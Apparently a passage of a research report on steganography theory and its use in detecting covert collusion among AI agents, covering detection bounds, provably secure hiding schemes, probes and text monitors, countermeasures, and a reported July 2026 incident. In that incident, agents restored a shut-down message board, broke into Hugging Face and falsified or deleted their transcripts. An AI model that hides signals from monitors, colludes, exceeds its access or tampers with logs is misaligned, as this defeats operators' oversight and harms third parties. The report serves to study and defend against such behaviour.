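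Evolving senders adapt slowly too, because they also depend on mutations and cannot study the detector. More importantly, biologists mostly see contests after many rounds and have to infer the earlier ones. Species that failed to hide may have died out, which biases the record towards successful escapes. A signal may also have changed for reasons unrelated to predators. Crampton (2013), in *Proximate and ultimate causes of signal diversity in the electric fish Gymnotus*, lists confusion with related species and competition for mates alongside predators as possible causes of the variety in electric signals. A fish that added a second phase so its own species could recognise it would, by accident, also have become harder for catfish to detect.

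## Signals that no added feature can reveal

Electric fish hide from catfish at frequencies that a different receptor could pick up, and HUGO's messages became easier to detect once somebody measured the histogram at 90. In both cases the signal left a trace that another measurement could catch. A sender leaves no such trace if the complete observation has the same distribution with a signal as without one. Any feature computed from that observation then also has the same distribution in both cases, so the blind region persists however many features the detector adds.

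### Measuring the departure from innocent behaviour

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, which revises a paper from 1998, defines the security of a hiding scheme by a single number. Let P be the innocent distribution of the complete observation x, and Q its distribution when the sender is active. The number is the relative entropy between them,

ε = Σ P(x) ln(P(x) / Q(x)),

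measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical, and Cachin calls such a scheme perfectly secure.

Suppose a man answers a colleague's daily "How are you?" with "fine" 60% of the time and "good" 40% of the time. He then starts sending secret bits in his replies, with "fine" for 0 and "good" for 1. If both bits are equally common, he gives each answer half the time, and ε is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.5), or about 0.020 nats per reply.

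A small ε limits every possible detector. Let p be a detector's false-alarm rate and q its detection rate. Reducing an observation to a verdict, flag or pass, discards information, and discarding information cannot increase relative entropy. The relative entropy between the verdicts is therefore at most ε:

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ ε.

The left side is at least 2(q − p)². Both expressions are zero when q equals p. As q rises above p, the left side grows at the rate (q − p)/(q(1 − q)) and 2(q − p)² grows at the rate 4(q − p), which is never faster because q(1 − q) is at most ¼. So 2(q − p)² ≤ ε, and hence

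q ≤ p + √(ε/2).

In the example, √(ε/2) is about 0.10. A detector that flags "good" has a detection rate of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 40%, a difference of 0.10, so it practically reaches the limit.

Ghanem (2026), in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, applies this bound to AI agents that might secretly coordinate. The paper's experimental figures are placeholders, so only its theory is useful here. With an ε of 0.005 nats, no detector's detection rate can exceed its false-alarm rate by more than 5 percentage points. But the relative entropies of independent observations add, so 100 such observations have a total ε of 0.5 nats, which raises the limit to 50 points. The table compares the limit with the best result a detector can achieve when a measurement follows a bell curve and the signal shifts it by a tenth of a standard deviation, which also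 amounts to 0.005 nats per observation.

| Independent observations | Total ε in nats | Limit on detection rate minus false-alarm rate | Best result in the bell-curve case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 5 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 0.05 | 16 points | 13 points |
| 100 | 0.5 | 50 points | 38 points |
| 400 | 2 | No limit | 68 points |
| 2,500 | 12.5 | No limit | 99 points |

When senders are rare, a detector needs a very low false-alarm rate, and at such rates the inequality for verdicts is much stricter than the square-root formula. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and an ε of 0.005, the inequality limits the detection rate to 0.8%, while the square-root formula allows 5.1%. With 100 observations, the inequality's limit rises to about 40%, but in the bell-curve case the detector catches only 1.8% of senders.

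A sender with a small but positive ε therefore avoids detection only for a while. If ε is exactly zero, the total stays at zero for any number of observations.

### Choosing among innocent documents

Few senders have a formula for innocent behaviour, but some can produce innocent examples on demand, for instance by taking more photographs. *Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, 2002) showed how to hide a message by choosing among such examples.

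The sender and receiver share a secret key that selects a pseudorandom function. The function turns a document and a counter into a single bit, and nobody without the key can feasibly distinguish its outputs from coin tosses. To send a 1, the sender draws innocent documents until the function returns 1, then posts the last one drawn. The receiver applies the same function to it and recovers the 1. Both then advance the counter, so the same document may stand for a different bit next time.

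The security proof replaces the pseudorandom function with a truly random one. The sender's choice is then unrelated to what the documents contain, so the posted ones should be distributed like innocent ones. A detector that could still recognise the real sender could be used to distinguish the pseudorandom function from a random one, which is infeasible by assumption. Hopper and colleagues also prove that secure hiding in this sense is possible exactly when one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and ordinary encryption with a short key also depends on them.

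The full version of the paper corrects a small error in this construction that occurs when documents repeat. Suppose one document appears 75% of the time and another 25%. A random function gives the wanted bit to only the common document a quarter of the time and to only the rare one another quarter. The rest of the time, both get the same bit. A sender who keeps drawing until the bit is right will therefore post the common document 25% + ½ × 75% = 62.5% of the time instead of 75%, and a detector could notice the difference.

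A sender can avoid this by drawing at most twice. If the first document has the right bit, the sender posts it, and if not, the sender posts the second document whatever its bit. If the function is random, every first document has the same one-half chance of passing, so the posted documents keep exactly their innocent distribution. But about a quarter of the bits arrive wrong, even if documents rarely repeat. An error-correcting code can fix these errors, but it leaves at most 0.19 bits of message per document. If each document is an email, a message of 100 characters at 8 bits each takes at least 4,200 emails. It would still take 800 at one bit per document, the rate that *Distribution-Preserving Steganography Based on Text-to-Speech Generative Models* (2018) gives for schemes of this kind.

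### Matching a known distribution exactly

A sender who knows the probability of every possible document can hide much more. Generative models provide these probabilities for their own output. A language model, for example, writes by computing a probability for each possible next word and drawing one.

The man who normally answers "fine" 60% of the time and "good" 40% of the time can use his knowledge of these rates to hide a message. He shares a key of random bits with the receiver and flips each message bit where the key has a 1. The resulting bits are as random as coin tosses, whatever the message was. He answers "fine" for each 0, and for each 1 he answers "good" 80% of the time and "fine" 20% of the time. He then says "fine" in 50% + 10% = 60% of his replies, exactly as before, so ε is zero.

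His colleague knows that "good" means 1, but "fine" means 0 with a probability of only 5/6, so the colleague needs later replies to be sure. A reply conveys 0.61 bits on average, compared with 1 bit for the naive scheme that changed the frequencies.

A rule of this kind is a coupling, a joint distribution of two quantities (here the secret bit and the reply) that preserves the distribution of each. Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues (2022), in *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling*, prove that a scheme is perfectly secure if and only if it uses a coupling. Choosing the reply independently of the secret bit is also a coupling, but it conveys nothing. The information conveyed is the entropy of the secret bit plus the entropy of the reply, minus their joint entropy. The first two entropies are fixed, so the coupling with the lowest joint entropy conveys the most.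 In the example, the joint entropy is 1.97 bits if the reply is independent of the secret bit and 1.36 bits under the rule above, so each reply under that rule conveys 0.61 bits.

Finding the best coupling exactly is infeasible for large problems, but fast methods come within one bit of the lowest possible joint entropy. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues divide the disguised message into blocks. For each new word, the sender picks the block the receiver is most uncertain about and couples it with the model's probabilities for the next word. The sender then draws a word from that coupling and updates its record of what the receiver can infer. The receiver runs the same model and makes the same updates.

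Tests of this method used GPT-2 (a language model), WaveRNN (a speech model), Image Transformer (an image model) and uniform noise to hide strings of 80 random bits. The measured relative entropy was no larger than the computer's rounding error, while that of three earlier schemes was usually many orders of magnitude larger. With blocks of 20 bits, the new method also hid more data per word or sound sample than the earlier schemes on all three generative models, but computing the coupling then took longer than running the model.

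Schroeder de Witt and colleagues estimate that 30 seconds of synthetic voicemail could hide 225 kilobytes, but they probably meant kilobits. The speech model's output averages 0.35 bits of randomness per token. If the model produces 24,000 tokens a second, 30 seconds of speech contains only about 252 kilobits of randomness, and no perfectly secure scheme can hide more than that.

### What unlimited computing power would add

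Suppose a sender uses the scheme of Hopper and colleagues with a 128-bit key. A detector with unlimited computing power could try all 2¹²⁸ keys on the posted documents and count how many decode them into readable text. Given enough documents, the count is almost always zero if they are innocent, but it is at least one if they come from the sender, so Cachin's ε is well above zero. The count is a feature of data the detector already has, but a machine testing 10¹⁸ keys a second would need about ten trillion years to compute it.

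The detector learns nothing from the same search if the sender is perfectly secure. When the key is random, as long as the message and used only once, every possible message corresponds to some key. Trying all the keys therefore produces every readable text of that length, whether or not the documents are innocent.

Keys of that length are inconvenient, so a sender may use a program to stretch a short key into a long one. The coupling remains exact, but the disguised message is no longer truly random, and a search through the short keys could again reveal it. *Efficient Steganography with Provable Security Guarantees* (Kiayias, Raekow and colleagues, 2009) builds its scheme on a component that handles only messages shorter than the shared key.

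### The square-root law

Most senders know innocent behaviour only approximately, so each use of their scheme differs from it in some way. In the lecture slides *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems*, Ker (2010) explains how much such a sender can hide. In Ker's simplest model, the innocent material is n independent bits, each equal to 1 with probability a. The sender uses m of these positions for the message, and the bits there equal 1 with probability b.

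If β = m/n is the share of places used, the overall probability of a 1 moves from a to a + β(b − a). The relative entropy is zero when β is zero and can never be negative, so it starts out flat and, for small β, grows with the square of β:

ε ≈ n β² (b − a)² / (2a(1 − a)).

Substituting m/n for β turns this into a constant times m²/n. To keep ε below a fixed limit, m can grow no faster than √n, which is the square-root law.

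Suppose a is 50%, b is 60%, and the sender uses 5,000 of a million places. This adds about 500 ones to an expected 500,000, which is one standard deviation of the chance variation in the count. The total ε is 0.5 nats. With a hundred times as many places, the standard deviation is only ten times as large, or 5,000, so the sender can use 50,000 places at the same risk. If the sender kept using half a percent of the places, this would add 50,000 ones, or ten standard deviations, and anyone who counted them would notice.

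Ker states that if m grows faster than √n, a detector can become arbitrarily accurate just by counting ones, and that if m grows more slowly, every detector's performance eventually falls to that of guessing. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (Filler, Ker and Fridrich, 2009) extends the law to material in which each element depends on the one before, as neighbouring pixels do.

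The law means that an imperfect sender cannot safely keep up any fixed covert rate forever. Ghanem argues that there is a threshold rate below which detection does no better than chance. If the sender has any fixed mismatch, such a threshold can exist only for a given amount of material, and it falls as more material accumulates.

The payload in bits can grow slightly faster than the number of changes, because the sender also conveys information by choosing where to make them. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016) gives the safe payload as roughly √n × log n bits for √n changes. Choosing 5,000 places among a million can convey at most about 45,000 bits. Choosing 50,000 among 100 million can convey at most about 620,000 bits, which is about 14 times as many bits for ten times as many changes.

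Suppose a sender sends one batch a day and each day's ε is proportional to the square of that day's payload. If the sender does not know in advance how long the contest will last, it has to cut its payload slightly faster than 1/√t, where t is the number of days so far, to keep the total ε below a limit indefinitely. At exactly 1/√t, the daily contributions shrink as 1/t, but their sum still grows slowly without limit. It reaches 6.5 times the first day's value after a year and 8.8 times after ten years.

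### Tests on real pictures

After an experiment in 2004, Ker proposed that capacity might grow more slowly than the material. He conjectured the square root law in 2005 and first proved a version of it in 2006. In *The square root law of steganographic capacity*, Ker, Pevný and colleagues (2008) then tested the law on individual pictures with three real hiding methods. According to Ker's slides, the performance of detectors at the time followed the law.

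*Imperfect Stegosystems* (Filler, 2011) reports the largest payload that F5, a method for hiding data in JPEG images, could embed in pictures of different sizes while keeping a detector's P_E at a fixed value. Plotted on logarithmic scales against the number of non-zero AC coefficients, the payload followed lines with slopes of 0.53 and 0.54. The square-root law predicts a slope of 0.5, and a payload proportional to picture size would give 1. At the measured slopes, a picture 100 times larger would hold 11 to 12 times the payload. The logarithmic factor could explain some of the excess over 0.5, as could the limits of using one detector.

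The law describes what happens as a sender uses more material of the same kind, so it is a poor guide for comparing pictures that differ in more than size. *A study on the invariance in security whatever the dimension of images* (2023) starts from the law with its logarithmic factor, which implies that a payload of 0.4 bits per pixel in a picture of 256 by 256 pixels should fall to about 0.23 in one of 512 by 512. According to the study, this result can't be used as it stands, because a smooth picture is much less secure than a textured one of the same size.

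The law does not apply to some senders. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) notes that its proofs make fairly restrictive assumptions about the hiding scheme, and that under other models the safe payload grows in proportion to the amount of material. For example, the law does not limit a perfectly secure sender, which adds nothing to ε however much it sends.

### Why real senders fall short

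Perfect hiding requires exact knowledge of innocent behaviour, or perfect samples of it. Filler, Ker and Fridrich doubt that anyone will ever have either for digital photographs. HUGO's model was very large but still wrong at its edge. The detector's model is also wrong, so in practice an imperfect sender may be safe for longer than the theory implies.

Sampling doesn't fully solve the problem either. Hopper and colleagues call the supply of samples the weakest point of their constructions. Their proofs require independent samples from the same situation. A person who writes several versions of one email cannot provide them, because each draft influences the next.

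A language model can provide independent draws, but only from the model itself. If the other users of a forum are people, the whole difference between the model's writing and theirs counts towards ε, even when the hidden message adds nothing to that difference. If the difference were only 0.005 nats per word and words were independent, the bound would no longer protect the sender after 400 words. The GPT-2 experiment therefore shows perfect hiding only among other texts that GPT-2 produced with the same settings and prompt.

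The need for a shared key is a second obstacle, because spammers cannot share a key with recipients who are strangers. Legitimate mail seldom resembles an advertisement for pills, so ε is above zero and some feature can reveal the spam. An influence operator's posts blend in more easily, because sincere supporters of the same cause write similar ones.

*Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) concludes that perfect security requires no shared secret, but this only moves the secret from the hiding step to encryption. If the decoding method is public, a detector can apply it to everybody's documents. Innocent documents normally decode to random bits, so the sender's documents must do the same for the two distributions to match. The sender therefore has to encrypt a readable message before hiding it.

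von Ahn and Hopper, in *Public-Key Steganography*, show that two people who have never exchanged a secret can still hide messages from a detector with limited computing power, and that against an unlimited one this is impossible. The square-root law also needs a key. Ker notes that the sender and receiver must keep the choice of places secret, and that the law fails unless the key grows at least in proportion to the payload. A program that generates all its hiding places from one short password does not meet this condition, although a detector would need an infeasible search to exploit it.

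The randomness in the innocent material sets the maximum covert rate. If a clerk answers a question with "yes" 99% of the time, each answer contains only 0.08 bits of randomness, so a 100-bit message needs at least 1,240 answers. Intruders often have even less randomness to use, because many programs do nearly the same thing every time. Intruders also need to cause an effect, and if that effect depends on a conserved feature that is rare in innocent behaviour, ε stays above zero however well they hide their commands.

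Finally, the theorems assume that the observer only watches. Hopper and colleagues recall that censors in the Second World War sometimes deleted innocent-looking sentences at random. A censor who could replace every document with a new, innocent one would destroy every hidden message. If the censor can make only limited changes, the sender can repeat each bit. If each copy has a 10% chance of failing, three independent copies have a 0.1% chance of all failing. A website that recompresses uploaded pictures makes such changes even if nobody suspects anything.

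### Telling the two kinds of blind region apart

Whether more features can shrink a blind region depends on the ε of the complete observation.

| Sender | Complete observation | Effect of adding features |
|---|---|---|
| Uses an imperfect model of innocent behaviour | Differs from innocent | Can improve detection, especially as material accumulates |
| Samples innocent documents perfectly, with a short key | Differs, but only a search through the keys shows it | None that anyone could feasibly compute |
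| Uses an exact coupling and a random key as long as the message | Has the innocent distribution | None |

Designers who see a P_E of 0.5 can't tell from it whether they have missed the right feature or no such feature exists. More data can establish that ε is above zero but never that it is exactly zero, and Ker asks how anyone could know that a real scheme is perfect. An analyst with a captured copy of the sender's program can learn more by checking whether it uses a coupling, where its probabilities come from and how long its key is.

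Even if ε is zero, the defender can still observe something other than the messages. Oxford Sparks' *New breakthrough enables perfectly secure digital communications* gives the example of a steganography app on the user's phone. Inspecting the phone adds a new sensor, and Cachin's guarantee for the messages does not cover what that sensor records. The guarantee may not cover the messages' arrival times either. Hopper and colleagues include a time stamp with every bit, so a sender must also make the timing look innocent to meet their definition.

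## Hidden signals between language models, and ways to remove them

Language models increasingly work in groups. A company may have one copy of a model write code and another review it, with the two exchanging messages in ordinary English. People usually call models agents if they use tools and work through a task over many steps. Some agents in a group might coordinate on something their operator has not approved and hide the arrangement in their messages, which researchers call secret collusion. The sender and receiver are then both language models, and the detector is whatever the operator uses to monitor them.

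### A sender surrounded by its own kind of text

In the previous section, a message hidden in GPT-2's text was safe from detection only among other texts from GPT-2. Agents running on one model nearly meet that condition because their innocent messages also come from that model, but those messages still differ when the agents have different instructions.

Even with the right distribution, an agent cannot easily match its words to secret bits just by writing, because the software running the model picks each word at random from the model's probabilities. Tools may remove this obstacle. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Rippin and colleagues in which models with a coding environment implemented secure steganography.

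*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) estimates that hidden signals could carry several bits per token (a word or part of one). That is probably too high for predictable text such as tool calls, but at three bits per token, a 200-token message could hold 600 bits. Colluders often need far fewer. Ghanem expects one to three bits per round to be enough, and three bits can name which of eight suppliers should win an auction. If a defender removed 99% of the 600 bits, the six left would still be twice as many as the suppliers need.

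An agent that uses tools can also hide signals in more than its words. If it has to run five database queries, it can run them in 120 orders, which is enough to encode 6.9 bits. If it can also choose among eight pause lengths before each message, it gains up to three bits per pause. It can use formatting in the same way, for example by changing the order of the fields in a request.

### What models have managed to hide

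Much of the current work starts from two papers. According to Rose and colleagues, *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (2024), by Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, showed that the strongest models of the time could encode hidden information in natural-sounding text. *Hidden in Plain Text*, by Mathew, Matthews and colleagues, first appeared the same year and showed that simple hidden codes can also emerge without anyone asking for them, when training rewards something they help achieve.

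Rose and colleagues tested newer models at blackjack. One agent tracked the cards already dealt, which shows when a large bet is worth making, and signalled this to a second agent through ordinary table talk. The second agent used the signal to set its bets. Two honest agents played at the same table. The colluders privately agreed on a new code before each of 20 games. Strong Claude models that read the table talk could not tell these games from honest ones unless they had a few examples of the type of code. With examples from a different collusion task, Claude Sonnet caught 11 of the 20. The signal was therefore in the text, and the monitors mainly lacked the right examples, as detectors did with the learned image-hiding methods described earlier.

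Agents also often fail at collusion. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) told some members of a simulated committee to steer its vote towards an option that the evidence did not support. The agents ran on Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model. All the colluders voted for that option in only 412 of 1,000 attempts (41%). The rate was 43% among agents who had the same instruction but were told to act alone, so the colluders' private channel made no visible difference. When the instruction let agents choose whether to collude, 1,802 joined in and 560 refused.

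### Watching messages, actions and activations

Monitors for collusion differ mainly in what they observe. *Audit the Whisper* (Tailor, 2025) uses only what the agents write. According to Ghanem, it relies on mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If one supplier's choice of greeting predicts which supplier wins across many auctions, the greeting may be a signal. Ghanem points out that the method was built for a fixed family of codes and tested on agents without tools. Colluders can also hide this dependence by encrypting the signal with a shared key, because no one without the key can then use the greeting to predict the winner.

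In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) observe agents' actions as well as their messages. The agents share a task such as scheduling meetings or transferring hospital patients. An agent's regret is how much better it could have done by choosing differently while the others kept their choices. If the members of a suspected group have less regret on average than the other agents, the group has an advantage. A separate language model reads the messages and scores them for collusion from 0 to 5.

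Nakamura and colleagues tested nineteen models by giving two agents a private channel and comparing the results with those of groups that had only a public one.

| Instructions to the two agents | Models whose pair gained an advantage | Models whose message score rose by at least 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary task instructions | 11 of 19 | 2 of 19 |
| Maximise the pair's joint reward | 15 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

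They call the first row's gains unprompted collusion. But any gain above zero counted, so even if the channel had no effect, eleven or more models would show a gain about a third of the time. In one of their examples of unprompted messages, an agent only suggests how to divide the tasks to avoid duplicate work. The private channel also gave the pair more chances to communicate, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate this effect from that of secrecy. The second row is stronger evidence, since chance would produce fifteen or more gains only about 1% of the time.

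Across models, the two measures hardly agreed. Some pairs planned collusion in their messages but did not act on it, while others gained an advantage without writing anything that the judge found suspicious. A monitor that uses only one measure will miss whatever shows up only in the other.

Rose and colleagues' benchmark, NARCBench, tests probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while it writes. A monitor that reads only messages never records activations, so hiding a signal perfectly in the text does not by itself hide it from a probe. However, probes require access to the model's internals, which a company does not have for another company's agents.

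The probes were trained only on committee discussions. Rose and colleagues report their performance as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen colluding run scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On the blackjack games, the best method reached 0.99 to 1.00 for each of four models. On six other kinds of task, such as sabotaging code reviews, the best method caught 38% of colluding runs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The blackjack test had too few honest games to show whether false alarms are rare. A detector that flags none of the 20 could still have a true false-alarm rate of up to 14%.

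They also tried the probes on agents that nobody had told to collude. Pairs of agents had to review each other's work, but a software fault kept them from sending enough of it to check properly. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent approved the work anyway, and only two of those rounds contained any explicit talk of collusion. Three of the five probe methods did no better than guessing, and the best had an AUROC of 0.73. Rose and colleagues are unsure whether these agents were colluding or judging badly, so flaws in the probes may not fully explain the low scores.

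### Detecting the instruction instead of the decision

In NARCBench, every colluder had received an instruction to collude and no honest agent had. A probe could therefore score perfectly by recognising the instruction. Mohsin and Rahman tested this by adding agents that received the same instruction and a note saying they had decided to refuse. A probe of the published type could not distinguish these refusers from colluders (AUROC 0.46). Mohsin and Rahman also rebuilt AcMAS, another published detector, which flags agents whose activations differ from normal. Their version flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers.

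They then trained a probe with refusers among its innocent examples, and its AUROC for telling the two apart rose to 1.00. But when they removed the instruction and the private messages from the model's input, leaving the agents' public messages, the AUROC fell to 0.61, so most of the apparent success had come from the prompt. NARCBench's blackjack players also had private instructions, so those near-perfect scores may have the same explanation, although Mohsin and Rahman did not test that game.

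A different probe, trained on agents that had all received the same prompt and chosen for themselves whether to collude, still reached 0.73 with the instruction removed, so the activations seem to contain some trace of the decision. This probe caught 45% of collusion attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate. Mohsin and Rahman also trained the collusive goal into the model so that no prompt mentioned it, and the probes separated these agents from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.995. They caution that the probes may have detected some other effect of that training.

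Monitors that read only the committee's discussion did much worse. In 57% of attempts, no colluder publicly argued for the target before the vote. Mohsin and Rahman built a monitor that was given every agent's public position in every round, and it caught only 5% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate. A simple word-count classifier caught 20% and a language model judge caught 25%, so 5% is not the ceiling for text monitors that they take it to be. The colluders' wording must have contained clues beyond their positions.

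Probes can also lose accuracy once agents know about them. Mohsin and Rahman describe an experiment by Das and colleagues in which warning the colluders reduced the number caught at a fixed threshold but barely changed the AUROC. The scores had shifted but stayed in much the same order, which is imperfect mimicry in the terms of the first section, so a new threshold could recover most of the loss.

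### Scoring a detector over several rounds

Testing a detector once against a fixed code is weak evidence of how well it will work after the senders change the code. Ghanem therefore proposes letting a simulated sender revise its code over several rounds, while still conveying a minimum number of bits, and measuring the detector's performance after each revision. One summary is the average AUROC over the rounds. Another is the half-life, the round by which the AUROC has fallen halfway from its starting value to 0.5.

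For example, suppose one detector starts at 0.98 and then scores 0.70, 0.62, 0.60 and 0.60 over four rounds. Its average is 0.63 and its half-life is one round. A second detector starts at 0.88 and then scores 0.84, 0.80, 0.77 and 0.75. Its average is 0.79, and it has not reached its half-life by the fourth round. The usual test would favour the first detector, although the second is clearly better against a sender that adapts. (These numbers are invented.)

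In the procedure as Ghanem describes it, the sender adapts but the detector never retrains, so the score measures how long a fixed detector lasts. A fuller score would also include the detector's performance after retraining in each round. In the image experiment by Tang and colleagues, the detector performed far better after retraining.

For an imperfect sender, Ghanem's threshold rate, r*, below which no monitor does better than chance, depends on how long the monitor watches. Suppose that sending r bits per round changes the sender's behaviour by a relative entropy of cr², where c is a constant, and that the sender stays safe as long as the total over n rounds is at most B. Then

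r* = √(B / (cn)).

Under the square-root law, a sender that is safe at 1 bit per round for 100 rounds must stay below 0.1 bits per round over 10,000 rounds. Ghanem suggests that auditors use r* as an upper limit on what could have passed unnoticed, but for an imperfect sender r* means little without the length of observation.

The monitor also has to keep evidence from one session to the next. If it starts afresh with every session, n never grows beyond one session, and Ghanem warns that such monitors will miss a message spread over several. The proposed remedy is to give each agent a permanent identifier and combine that agent's records across sessions.

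The formula also shows that tools raise r*, whereas Ghanem says they lower it. If the sender divides its message equally among k independent carriers, each contributes c(r/k)², so the total per round is cr²/k. The safe rate is then √k times higher, so four carriers double it. By the paper's own definition, a lower r* would make more rates detectable, but Ghanem's conclusion that tools help the sender is still right.

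Colluders can also stop signalling once they have an agreement. Suppliers who arrange to win auctions in alphabetical order need to settle this only once. After that, there is no hidden message to find, and a detector can detect the collusion only from the pattern of winners and prices.

### The message board of July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, after coordinating on an unauthorised message board. OpenAI says it intended its agents to stay isolated from one another in most training and evaluation settings. But they had access to a shared, OpenAI-hosted service for installing software, and they first used it to communicate in May, according to OpenAI's technical report. They left one another notes by saving files in a repository, according to Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for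 months* (2026).

Two employees of the AI evaluator METR and one of the AI safety group Redwood Research wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They spent a total of six days at OpenAI. One of them, Greenblatt (2026), writes in a summary of the same title that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used the board between July 7 and 13. Cybersecurity Dive reports a volume of about 70,000 messages and files, or nearly 60 per agent.

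The notes were files on a service that OpenAI ran, and at least one detector flagged the activity, so the channel was not hidden in this report's sense. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alert on June 27, and that staff traced it to agents using the board but decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. Better detector features would not have changed that decision. Nextgov's *OpenAI agents rebuilt internal message board in lead-up to Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the agents found a way to bring the board back after engineers shut it down, so closing one channel without watching for its return was not enough.

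Such a board should be much easier to detect than a code in table talk. Agents that are supposed to be isolated should exchange no messages, so even one file that one agent writes and another reads is suspicious. The detector would still need information about which runs allowed communication and which shared files were ordinary software.

Some concealment did occur, since Cybersecurity Dive reports that the agents found ways to falsify or delete their own transcripts. This differs from a blind region because a detector cannot rely on any feature of a record that the sender can rewrite. An operator can protect against it by storing the logs where agents cannot access them.

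We cannot tell from the investigation how well OpenAI's monitoring worked before July. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the company asked METR and Redwood to examine only July 7 to 13, when the agents had already been communicating for about two months. The incident also does not show how well such agents could hide messages in ordinary text, because agents with an open board had little reason to try.

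### Leaving less room for a signal

An operator can also change the messages on their way to the receiver. If a processing step turns many different messages into the same one, the receiver cannot tell which was sent, so even a perfect sender cannot use the differences between them to carry a signal. The operator does not need to know the code or that a signal is present.

Ghanem recommends several such measures but does not test them, so the table gives calculated upper limits for some hypothetical cases instead of measurements. These limits ignore the risk of detection, which would reduce how much a careful sender could use.

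| Measure | What carries the signal | Limit before | Limit after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | 200 choices between two equivalent words | 200 bits | 5.8 bits |
| Fixed format | A free comment of 50 tokens at 3 bits each | 150 bits | 3 bits |
| Added noise | The length of a pause before a message | 3.3 bits | 0.08 bits |
| Batching | The second of the minute at which a message goes out | 5.9 bits | 1 bit |
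| Rate limit | 100 messages a day at 3 bits each | 300 bits | 30 bits |

In paraphrasing, a second model rewrites every message while keeping its meaning. If this reverses 40% of the sender's word choices, as the table assumes, an error-correcting code can still convey 0.029 bits per choice. That leaves 5.8 bits per message, averaged over many messages, which is more than the suppliers in Ghanem's auction need. According to Ghanem, Mathew and colleagues found that hidden codes that emerge in training can survive paraphrasing. Paraphrasing also requires an extra model run per message and can damage text whose exact wording matters, such as contracts, quotations or program code. The operator should keep the originals, because the rewritten messages may no longer contain the traces that a detector needs.

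Fixed formats remove some choices completely. If software sorts the fields of every request into a standard order and strips extra spaces, order and spacing can't carry a signal, and honest agents lose almost nothing. Replacing free-text comments with a menu restricts honest agents more, because a reviewer who finds a problem that is not on the menu cannot report it. A menu of eight reasons limits each comment to three bits, which is still enough to name one of eight suppliers.

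Random delays work particularly well against signals hidden in timing. If the sender varies its pauses with a standard deviation of s, and the added delays follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ, the sender can convey at most ½ log₂(1 + s²/σ²) bits per message. The table sets s to one second and raises σ from 0.1 to 3 seconds. At 3 seconds, the sender needs about 40 messages to convey three bits. To avoid negative delays, the operator would have to delay each message by about nine seconds on average, which is harmless in many tasks. Adding noise to the content is more harmful, because random changes to a bid or a drug dose would directly hurt honest users.

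With batching, the operator collects messages and releases them once a minute in a fixed order. The sender can still choose between sending in this batch and waiting for the next, and that choice can carry up to one bit. Requiring every agent to send a message each minute, even an empty one, removes this choice too. Batching delays replies, so a conversation with 20 replies would take about 20 minutes.

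Rate limits reduce the number of messages but not the capacity of each one. Cutting traffic to a tenth cuts a perfect sender's payload to a tenth. An imperfect sender loses less, because a detector also has fewer messages to examine. By the square-root law, that sender's safe payload falls only to about a third, while honest agents lose nine tenths of their messages.

### Choices among true statements

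Some signals survive all of these measures because they are part of the message's legitimate content. Ghanem's example is a review that begins with either a strength or a weakness. Both are true, but their order can convey one bit of information, which survives any paraphrase that keeps the order.

A template that always puts strengths first would remove that bit, but the reviewer still decides which points to mention. If eight criticisms are true and the reviewer picks two, there are 28 possible pairs, which can carry up to 4.8 bits. Requiring all eight in a fixed order would remove this choice too, but the reader would no longer learn which two the reviewer considers most important. The reviewer must remain free to choose the verdict, or the review is useless, so a colluder can still send a signal when two verdicts are equally defensible.

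Nakamura and colleagues tested two remedies that target collusion more directly, auditing the private channel and checking agents' claims against shared records. They report that both significantly reduced collusion. Checking claims works against false statements, such as a story that a colleague is away all week, but it cannot stop an agent from choosing which true statements to make.

A defender can still look at what the collusion achieves. Colluders who want a larger share must end up with one, so their advantage over the other agents is close to a conserved feature, but the performance of the whole system need not change. In the hospital task, Nakamura and colleagues told some groups to benefit themselves without harming the overall result. Groups that included the agent in charge of shared resources usually gained an advantage, while overall regret stayed at its normal level of 0.04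 to 0.09. *Colosseum* measures this advantage for groups whose members are already known. A real monitor would have to check every possible group, but eight agents form only 247 groups of two or more. The harder problem is that an agent can also do better than the others for innocent reasons.

The operator can also limit what a hidden message can achieve. When Nakamura and colleagues told groups to damage the hospital's overall result, groups that included the resource agent raised regret to 0.16–0.30. Groups without it reached 0.13–0.20 with GPT models and only 0.07 with Kimi K2. Requiring independent approval for the resource agent's decisions would therefore reduce V, even if all the colluders' messages stayed hidden.
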